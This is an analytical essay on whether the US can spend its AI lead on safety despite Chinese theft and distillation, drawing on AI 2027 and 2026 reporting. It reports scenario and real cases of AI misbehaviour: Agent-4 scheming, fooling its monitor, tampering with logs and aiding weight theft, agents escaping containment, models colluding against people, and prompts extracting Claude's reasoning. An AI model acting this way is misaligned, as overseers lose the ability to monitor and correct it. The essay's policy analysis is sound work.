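In *AI 2027*, China's intelligence agencies expect to get only one chance to steal a model from OpenBrain, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. In 2026 they could try to take Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly half. If they wait, they might get a better model, or OpenBrain might become too secure. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

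A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, but too late to stop it. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has cut its main computing site off from outside networks.

The theft briefly puts DeepCent almost level with OpenBrain. OpenBrain runs Agent-2 in three huge data centres to produce training data and uses two more to keep improving the model. By March it has Agent-3. DeepCent has far fewer chips and first has to get the stolen Agent-2 running efficiently. By August it is two months behind and moving at about half OpenBrain's pace.

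Stolen weights therefore close the gap in capability but not the gap in speed. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes the same argument in reply to readers who thought the scenario underestimated China, saying that theft never lets China fully close the gap because "it all comes down to compute". (The post puts China three to six months behind through 2028, compared with two months in the scenario itself.) But this argument assumes that the leader keeps using its compute to move ahead, and in the slowdown ending China does catch up.

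### A theft before a pause, and one in the middle

Suppose the United States is ahead by seven months of American progress, and China works at half the American speed because it is short of chips. If American companies halt on 1 January and nobody steals anything, China needs 14 months to catch up. The last column of the table assumes that American companies stay halted for all 14 months.

| Theft of the best American model | American safety work before parity | China's position after 14 months |
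| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 months | Level |
| 31 December | None | 7 months ahead |
| 1 August | 7 months | 3.5 months ahead |

The August theft does half as much damage, because the Americans have already used half their time. It might even do some good if they had retrained the model by then and the thieves took the new version, because China would get the safety work too. In *AI 2027*, the world would be safer if DeepCent stole Safer-2 than if it stole Agent-4, which is about as capable.

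A country that doesn't pause can recover from a theft. If both countries kept working after 31 December, the United States would gain half a month on China every month and have its seven-month lead back after 14 months. It could slow to half speed and still stay level with China, and at anything faster it would slowly rebuild its lead.

Theft may also be most likely at the start of a pause. In *AI 2027*, the spies wait because a better model is coming. Once a leader announces that it will stop improving its models, spies have no reason to wait, and if it also announces a security programme, they have a reason to act before it takes effect.

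### Which thieves a company can stop

*AI 2027* takes its security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the most capable attackers a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and the company's own insiders |
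| SL4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Unlike SL4, SL5 is meant to protect against a state that has made stealing the model a top priority. A government would do that if it thought the model could decide the balance of power, so a company that wanted to rely on its lead over China would eventually need SL5.

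In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is at security level 2 (SL2) in early 2026, which is typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff. It reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Defence against states is "barely on the horizon", and the theft happens in February 2027.

There is less evidence about real companies. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies are far from secure against states, and in October 2026 Parrack wrote that they were not on track to reach that level of security and would probably need help. But he bases this on RAND's 2024 report, and companies may have improved their security since then. OpenAI's failures to contain its own agents in 2026 are more recent evidence, though containing an AI is a somewhat different problem from stopping spies.

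Attackers are improving too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its hacking tools automatically whenever security software detected them. This suggests that a company can become less secure even if its defenses stay the same, although the case involved general espionage rather than the theft of model weights.

It is unclear how long reaching SL5 would take. If it took three years, a seven-month lead would cover only about a fifth of that time. Less complete security would still help, because a state would have to make the theft a priority to steal from a company that had moved from SL3 to SL4. A slowdown also makes security easier to adopt. Isolating computers and limiting who can use them hinders research, which matters much less to a company that has already decided to go slower than to one in a race.

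### What distillation is worth

Protecting a model's weights does nothing to stop distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that a distiller needs only the model's answers, which it can get as a customer. Once one Chinese company has trained on those answers, others can distil from its model.

Distillation lets the follower skip some of the most expensive work. According to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese company can train on the American models' outputs instead of repeating all the trial and error. American hardware also produces this training data, which frees the Chinese company's own chips for other work.

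According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that the American compute advantage should produce by itself. IFP bases this estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's measurement. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings at a little over three months each.

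The figure for distillation is the weakest part of the estimate, and ChinaTalk itself calls the available evidence scarce. Hindustan Times describes a DeepSeek experiment in which training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Distillation can therefore help a weak model a great deal, but DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model, and a model near the frontier has much less to learn from a strong one than a small model does.

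The match with the observed gap is also less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies are nine months ahead once unreleased models are included. If that is right, distillation can explain only four of the 13 months, and fewer if the American compute advantage is smaller than 16 to 1.

Two other estimates give a similar result:

| Estimate | Lead with distillation | Lead without it |
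| --- | --- | --- |
| IFP | About 6.5 months | About 13 months |
| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | 6–9 months | 12–18 months |
| Saif Khan, Centre for Technology & Statecraft | 3–6 months | Almost double |

Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, gave his figures at a conference in July 2026, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Khan's estimate is in Hindustan Times. All three suggest that distillation cuts the lead roughly in half, but they may rely on much of the same evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

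*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) strongly disagrees. It accepts that data from frontier models is a very good way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If that is right, Chinese companies must be making up for their lack of chips in some other way, perhaps by using them more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American companies can run more experiments and should therefore find more improvements. Chinese efficiency gains also spread to American companies.

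An average lead in months hides large differences between skills. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged": a little data can help enormously with a skill that a company has no good way to train, and much less with others. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, and are also closest to the United States there. The lead in coding matters more than the average lead because most AI research is software work.

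A copy is also not always worse than the original. In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that secretly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer consistently holds, citing the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Still, copying has limits. The founder of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, he argued that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap, and that surpassing Claude that way would be hard.

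### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic published two sets of figures in 2026 on what it calls illicit distillation. The first appeared in February in its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The second appeared in September, and the table gives those figures as reported by Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). An exchange is a request to Claude and Claude's answer.

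| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, June–July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, no total given |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers and fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers and thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi.

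Copying can begin almost as soon as a new model is available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train its own model on the answers, but it could start collecting them almost immediately.

The totals rose from 16 million exchanges in the February report to about 190 million for the four companies with totals in September. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and neither total shows how much the Chinese models improved, since a company might use millions of exchanges for routine work such as cleaning up existing data. But according to Anthropic, Alibaba used a fixed instruction to make Claude reveal its reasoning and trained its Qwen models on the results. It also used Claude to help build its training systems, which is a way of catching up that doesn't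 involve distillation.

China's commerce ministry says American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called an earlier accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He noted that distillation is a common technique, and American companies do distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but this doesn't address the claims about fake accounts.

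Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Straits Times article that carried the review, adds that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The FBI and two other US agencies also named six Chinese companies in a September warning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), though the US government isn't a neutral party either.

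### Can companies stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. In July, Chhabra said the company was closing millions of accounts a week for helping distillers.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The company might lose 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

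At the low end of Anthropic's estimate, a 90 percent cut to 190 million exchanges would leave 19 million, more than all the exchanges in the February report. At the high end, a 99 percent cut would leave about 2 million. Both companies are also judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

ChinaTalk describes some of the limits. Resellers in China offer access to Claude, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models. Hiding the reasoning also gives less protection to coding ability, because customers still need to see the code and many of the actions that produced it.

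Defences can help even when they only push distillers towards an older model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6. By November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* was citing a report that hidden reasoning had become a problem for DeepSeek.

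Even perfect defences would take time to widen the lead, because Chinese companies would keep everything they had already learned. The lead can grow by at most one month per month, and only if Chinese progress stops completely. On IFP's figures, doubling the lead from 6.5 months to 13 would take at least 6.5 months of American progress at normal speed. If losing access to American models only halved China's pace, the doubling would take 13 months. A government that wants a longer lead to spend would have to stop distillation well before it slows its own companies down. Once they slow down, there is also less new work to copy.

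### Is a lead worth spending if China can steal it?

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase much or all of it overnight. One could conclude that spending the lead is futile, since a government might halt its companies for seven months of safety work and find one week in that China has the same models.

The risk of theft is a good argument against a complete halt under poor security, but a much weaker one against slowing down. A country that keeps going faster than its rival can rebuild its lead after a theft, and with far more compute it may be able to do that while still developing AI more slowly than it could. Racing doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives thieves a more dangerous model to steal.

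Parrack concludes instead that the United States should use a slower pace to secure its companies. If China had a one in five chance of stealing the best model in any given month, a pause that would otherwise last 14 months would last less than five on average. If security work in the first two months cut that chance to one in 20, the average would rise to almost eight months. Alignment research could continue in the meantime, since different people would do much of the security work.

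These probabilities are made up, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Early security work is worthwhile whenever theft is fairly likely and a few months of work can make it much less likely. It fails if only SL5 would make a difference and reaching SL5 takes years. In that case, the United States would need either an agreement with China or a slowdown it could sustain after a theft.

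Putting security first could also become an excuse for never slowing down. Qian writes that several people in Washington told her the United States needs stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that it can be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A government could make the same mistake with security by waiting for a level of protection that its companies may not reach for years. It could avoid this by slowing down while security work is under way and saving a complete halt for when the weights are harder to steal.

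## Whether China catches up when the US slows down

The usual objection to slowing down is that China won't slow down too. Amodei, quoted by Qian, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, draws a stronger conclusion. In a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, he says the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

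The objection is that China will draw level with the US and then take the lead. Both outcomes are much more likely if Chinese companies advance at the same speed regardless of what American companies do. ChinaTalk examined that assumption in December 2026 and concluded that slowing down is more compatible with keeping a lead than many people think.

### How much of China's speed is its own

Without drafting, China would be about twice as far behind, by ChinaTalk's estimate. Besides copying skills, a follower learns which problems it can solve. Epoch AI describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give OpenAI's o1 as an example. OpenAI said little about how the model worked, but its release in September 2024 showed that letting a model reason for longer could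 work at scale. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. (The one-month gap that Kokotajlo and Lifland give starts from the full version of o1 in December.)

Events in late 2026 partly tested how much Chinese companies depend on American ones. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. The article's sources are anonymous, and losing access to American models and chips isn't the same as having fewer new American models to copy. But the delays suggest that how fast Chinese companies move depends on what American ones do.

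Chinese labs copy American models partly by choice, though. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". Without distillation they would move more slowly, but they wouldn't stop. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same month it missed its target, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. A long American slowdown might encourage more of this original research.

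Qian doubts that China's other strengths would let it catch up during a US slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, and Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones. China's supply of raw data doesn't help much either, because progress increasingly depends on specialised training data.

If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies wouldn't slow down immediately, even if they depended heavily on American work, because they could still learn from the models already on sale. They would run out of things to learn from those models as they approached the American level, and to go further they would have to do the frontier research themselves. Catching up is therefore easier than overtaking. *America First* similarly argues that companies that depend on frontier models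 won't necessarily take the lead when those models stop improving.

### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk's first policy restricts what American companies can put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects the US to lose a sizable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous step, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its capability.

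By IFP's figures for a 16-to-1 advantage, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by a little over three months. The table shows roughly where the lead would settle. Keeping a fifth of the compute corresponds to Kokotajlo's proposal to cut research from around half of a company's compute to 10 percent.

| Research compute the US keeps | Lead before distillation | Lead if distillation still closes half | Lead if distillation still recovers 6.5 months |
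| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| A fifth | 5.5 months | 2.5 months | None |

The third column fits ChinaTalk's conclusion and is probably more realistic than the last, because a smaller lead leaves less to copy. But the calculation depends on the 16-to-1 ratio. If a leading American lab has only 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, keeping a fifth of it would leave the American lab with less research compute than its rival.

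How much progress a country loses by limiting automated research depends on when the limit begins. With a progress multiplier of 1.5, AI help makes overall progress only 25 percent faster, so giving it up slows research only a little. With a multiplier of 10, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. If China had that multiplier while the United States allowed no AI help, China could close a gap of seven months of human-pace progress in under seven weeks. A government that banned automated research would need to know whether China was automating its research.

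### Longer delays before release

Under ChinaTalk's second policy, companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. Chinese companies can't distil these models until they are released. If drafting gains China about six months and American companies add six months to their delays, Chinese companies lose access to roughly six months of new models. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

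The following table starts from a public gap of seven months and a true gap of nine months, which counts unreleased models. It adds six months to American release delays and shows how the result depends on what China loses.

| Progress China loses | Gap between public models | Gap including unreleased models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

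In the first row, China seems to have almost caught up even though the true gap hasn't changed. Politicians who judge the race by public rankings might abandon the policy for no good reason.

During a delay, China can still benefit from American work if researchers change jobs or spies steal the weights of an unreleased model. American companies would also lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk doesn't expect all of it to go to Chinese competitors.

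More importantly, a release delay doesn't slow capability growth inside American companies. A company could spend eight months testing a model for public use while using the same model to build its successor. The delay would protect customers from a dangerous release but not address dangers inside the company, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test. ChinaTalk suggests that a government could combine the two policies, using limits on research to slow capability growth and a release delay to give Chinese companies less to copy.

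### Turning compute into research speed

Parrack bases his case on hardware. A lab with more compute can run more experiments and more AI researchers at the same time, but with diminishing returns. His estimate that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's, if their AI is equally capable, fits a simple formula:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^a

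Parrack's figures imply that a = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or about 0.51, so research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

The American lab needs only 29 percent of its present research compute (1/3.5) to match its rival's compute and speed. With 57 percent, it would have twice its rival's research compute and work about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the other 43 percent for safety and security while its lead continued to grow. But Kokotajlo's cut to a fifth would leave it with 0.7 times its rival's research compute and about 84 percent of its rival's speed.

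If American research is really 1.9 times as fast, one would expect the lead to keep growing. Yet the gap was still close to its seven-month average in late 2026. There are two obvious explanations:

- Chinese labs make progress at about 53 percent of the American speed by themselves (1/1.9) and get the rest from drafting. If American companies halted and drafting stopped, closing a seven-month gap would take about 13 months. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year.
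- Chinese labs use their compute better than the formula implies. They would then continue at full speed and close the gap in seven months.

The difference is even larger if American companies cut their research compute to a fifth instead of halting, which would slow them to about 45 percent of their normal speed. China would catch up in about 13 months at its present speed, but would take almost seven years at 53 percent of that speed. The second figure is too high because American companies would still produce some new work for China to copy. Even so, China's dependence on American work affects the result far more than an error of a month or two in measuring the lead.

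Compute should matter more as AI does more of the research, because it will determine how many researchers a lab has as well as how many experiments it can run. If the exponent rose to 0.75, a 3.5-fold compute advantage would make research 2.6 times as fast. A limit that cut research compute to a fifth would also slow research more, to 30 percent of normal speed instead of 45 percent.

### If China pools its compute

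Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. The first is that China might combine its companies' compute while American companies stay divided, as happens in *AI 2027* before the American merger.

On Parrack's figures, pooling wouldn't be enough. He says that if China devoted half its total compute to research, each leading American lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. For example, if the US had 9 times as much compute as China, a lab with a fifth of American compute would have 1.8 times China's total, and could match half of China's total with 28 percent of its own. That lab would still have an advantage over China, but a much smaller one than the country's.

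China may also not need to match total American compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only a critical mass of chips, and that it had enough to match the leading American training runs of about 100,000 GPUs. CSIS thought China could possibly keep up as training runs grew to 300,000–500,000 GPUs, but expected a single frontier model to require millions by 2030. Pooling chips is therefore a greater threat in a race to train one particular model than in a long competition that requires many experiments.

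### If export controls fail

Parrack's second objection is more serious, because his argument depends on the compute advantage lasting. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, discusses IFP projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

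These ratios describe new compute, so the ratio of total compute would change more slowly. But if that ratio eventually fell from 9:1 to 2:1, and the advantage of individual labs shrank in proportion, a leading Chinese lab would have about 1.3 times the compute of its American counterpart. If the US government slowed its companies while selling China the chips to speed up, it would give up both of its advantages.

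A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits would have a major effect on the large training runs behind flagship models, while measures against distillation would affect smaller updates sooner.

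China might also make enough good chips of its own. Epoch AI found that the gap in raw computing power between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, based on Huawei's Ascend 910C and Nvidia's B200. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* is much more pessimistic. It forecasts that China won't have a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until late 2027, about five years after the H100 came out. By then, Nvidia's newest chip is projected to have 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

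A good chip is of limited use if China can't make enough. AI Futures Project expects SMIC, a major Chinese chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. The US compute advantage seems likely to survive a slowdown of about a year if the US enforces its controls. It is much less certain to survive ten years, since Alexander thinks China will probably solve its chip shortage in the 2030s.

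### If the US misjudges the gap

The third objection is that the US might fall behind by accident, perhaps because it overestimated its lead or missed a Chinese breakthrough. Parrack's figures suggest that it could recover. If an American lab fell three months behind and then resumed research at 1.9 times its rival's speed, it would gain 0.9 months per month and catch up in a little over three months.

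American companies could also learn from Chinese ones, since most Chinese companies publish their best models. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1's release. But China might stop publishing its models once it was ahead.

This recovery also assumes that the two labs' AI systems are equally good at research. If China overtook the US during an intelligence explosion, its better AI might more than make up for having fewer chips. So the same misjudgment would be much more dangerous late in a slowdown than early. The US government would need good intelligence on unreleased Chinese models before it used up the last months of its lead.

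### Ordinary safety rules cost much less

Many political arguments about losing to China concern measures much milder than pacing. Alexander considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover things like disclosing safety policies, testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers.

He estimates that the tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth or less of the $25–75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delays would raise the total to about 1 percent of the training cost. He adds another 1 percent for possible future rules on outside audits and chip tracking. After spending this 2 percent, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

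Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years of lead. At that rate, reducing the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens the lead by only three to six days. If he were wrong by a factor of five, so that the rules added 10 percent to training costs, the lead would still shrink by no more than a month.

Safety rules might even increase the US lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Alexander thinks a small rule now could also prevent a catastrophe that would lead to much harsher rules. His argument shows that "China will win" is a poor reason to reject basic testing, but not that a large cut in research compute would do as little harm to the US lead.

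### Can any AI lead last?

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing for Lawfare, think AI knowledge leaks too easily for a lead to last. Countries have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

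If American progress speeds up Chinese progress, as Arbel and Tokson argue, that is a problem for anyone who hopes to build up a long lead and spend it later. But it also weakens the case for racing, because slower American progress should slow China down too. Arbel and Tokson list measured pacing among the policies that become possible once governments stop thinking of AI as a race.

Their stronger challenge to Parrack is that the American lead depended largely on compute before o1, but reasoning models shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate instead of following. A Chinese method that needed only a ninth of the compute could cancel a 9-to-1 advantage in hardware.

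The American advantage would return once US companies learned the method, because they could use it with nine times as many chips. China would therefore have to keep its discovery secret, which is difficult if AI knowledge leaks as easily as Arbel and Tokson say. American labs are also more likely to find such methods first, because they have more compute for experiments. A secret Chinese breakthrough is possible, but not what one would normally expect.

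### What parity would cost

If China did catch up, the harm to the US would depend on how much a lead of a few months matters. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. *AI 2027* also treats a lead of months as potentially decisive. On this view, parity with China would be a serious loss for the US, and falling slightly behind could be disastrous.

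The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* disagrees, saying that AI has no single threshold that gives a decisive advantage. Asia Society expects competitors to replicate human-level AI and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even self-improving AI would give a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But even a brief lead could be decisive if one country can use it to disable the other.

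Even at parity, the US could deploy about nine times as much AI as China, and Parrack thinks the ratio could reach 17 to 1. If China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, and both spend half a unit on research, China has 0.5 units left for deployment and the US has 8.5. That calculation assumes that American companies together spend no more on research than China does. If five companies each spent as much on research as China does, the ratio would be 13 to 1.

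RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also emphasises total compute over the quality of the best models. It puts the US share of the world's compute at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent. China can still train good models, but has less compute for serving customers and trying new approaches.

More copies of a model can't always replace a better model. Nine copies of Kimi K3 might well have failed at the same hacking tasks as one. A country that uses up its lead may lose the ability to do things its rival can't do at all, though once its rival catches up, it can still do more of whatever both can do.

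That loss would probably matter most in hacking. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that a country with much better AI might be able to hack anyone who relied on a weaker model for defence. The victim couldn't retaliate in kind, because the stronger model would protect the attacker. If so, parity is much safer for the United States than being behind, but it also removes an advantage that might have discouraged Chinese attacks.

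The value of deployment depends on what the AI is doing. Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of accepting slightly worse models but using them in factories, drones and other machines. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. Nine times as much AI wouldn't help the US much if most of it answered trivial questions. But limiting research doesn't have to limit deployment, and moving compute from research to customers could strengthen the US in deployment, where China hopes to win.

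Parity could have a safety benefit. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the AI 2027 scenario for having the leading AI become immensely powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and virus sensors in buildings. He estimates that such measures, along with faster warnings and better immunity, could reduce the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold. An AI that already has a lot to lose would find a biological attack less attractive if it might fail.

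Buterin sees a single dominant AI as dangerous, and he worries about the idea that America must race to beat China. He still favours slowing superintelligence down. But his argument against a single dominant AI depends on the second-strongest AI being on humanity's side. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs work together against people, so having two powerful AIs doesn't protect anyone.

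How much it would harm the US for China to catch up also depends on when it happens. While people still do most AI research, a few months' lead is a modest technical advantage, and the US could probably lose it without serious harm. During an intelligence explosion, losing the same lead would matter much more.

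## Who decides to spend the lead

A company that slows down alone can spend only its own lead over its nearest rival, not the national lead. Suppose it is four months ahead of China and one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it alone halts on 1 January, the American rival catches up on 1 February, giving the company one month for safety work.

The company could stay halted anyway, but a company that halts alone gives up its own position and barely slows the frontier. By 1 May, China too would have caught up with it, and the American rival would be three months ahead of both. The national lead would have shrunk only from four months to three, and the best American model would be just one month less advanced than if nobody had stopped.

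The next table adds a third American company, three months behind the leader. It shows how long the leader would stay ahead of everyone who doesn't slow down.

| Who slows down | Full halt | Half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader alone | 1 month | 2 months |
| The top two American companies | 3 months | 6 months |
| All American companies | 4 months | 8 months |

The newsletter writer Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If he is right, those two could together spend much of the national lead on safety. Spending all of it would take an agreement among all the leading companies or a government order.

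### The 6–4 vote

In *AI 2027*, someone leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. Public anger follows, Congress issues subpoenas, and a committee of government officials and OpenBrain executives votes on whether to pause. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, for a pause in one and against it in the other, so two members switching sides would have reversed either decision.

The researchers who want to slow down have evidence from probes and adversarial tests that raised alarms, and from experiments on models they deliberately misaligned. The experiments show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming if it were there. None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming, and opponents of a slowdown reply that the probes and tests raise false alarms.

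How much the alarms should change a committee member's mind depends heavily on how often the probes raise them for honest models. Suppose a member starts with a 30 percent suspicion that Agent-4 is scheming, and the probes would raise alarms 90 percent of the time if it were. The alarms should increase that suspicion to only 44 percent if the probes also raise them for half of all honest models, but to 79 percent if they do so for a tenth. Measuring the false-alarm rate could therefore have changed more votes than another round of alarms.

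It wouldn't have answered the other argument for continuing, which is that Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it in secure data centres. To answer it, the committee would have needed evidence that Agent-4 could fool Agent-3. In the scenario it can, since it is much more capable and is skilled at looking good to its monitor.

A standard of proof agreed in advance might have mattered even more. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with several strong American companies, the president makes the decision. Two companies' AIs test each other for a week, but human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs. The White House refuses to run an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", so it shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By that standard, a member who was 44 percent sure that the AI was misaligned would vote to continue, and one who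 was 79 percent sure would vote to stop. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent risk would vote to stop in both cases.

The president's order comes too late in the scenario, since Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights. The scenario also shows how a company without a lead responds to doubts about its model. NeuroMorph, one of OpenBrain's rivals, learns that its model's cheating has become harder to catch. It raises the share of compute it spends on safety from 4 to 9 percent, but keeps developing new models because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

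### When Anthropic would stop

Anthropic's written policy on such decisions, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

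That condition concerns the company lead. A company four months ahead of China but one month ahead of an American rival might well decide it had no significant lead and keep going.

The condition makes sense for one company, because pausing with a rival close behind would barely delay dangerous AI. But if every company adopted it, nobody would pause in a close race, even if they all thought the next model was dangerous.

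In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he has since added another condition, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

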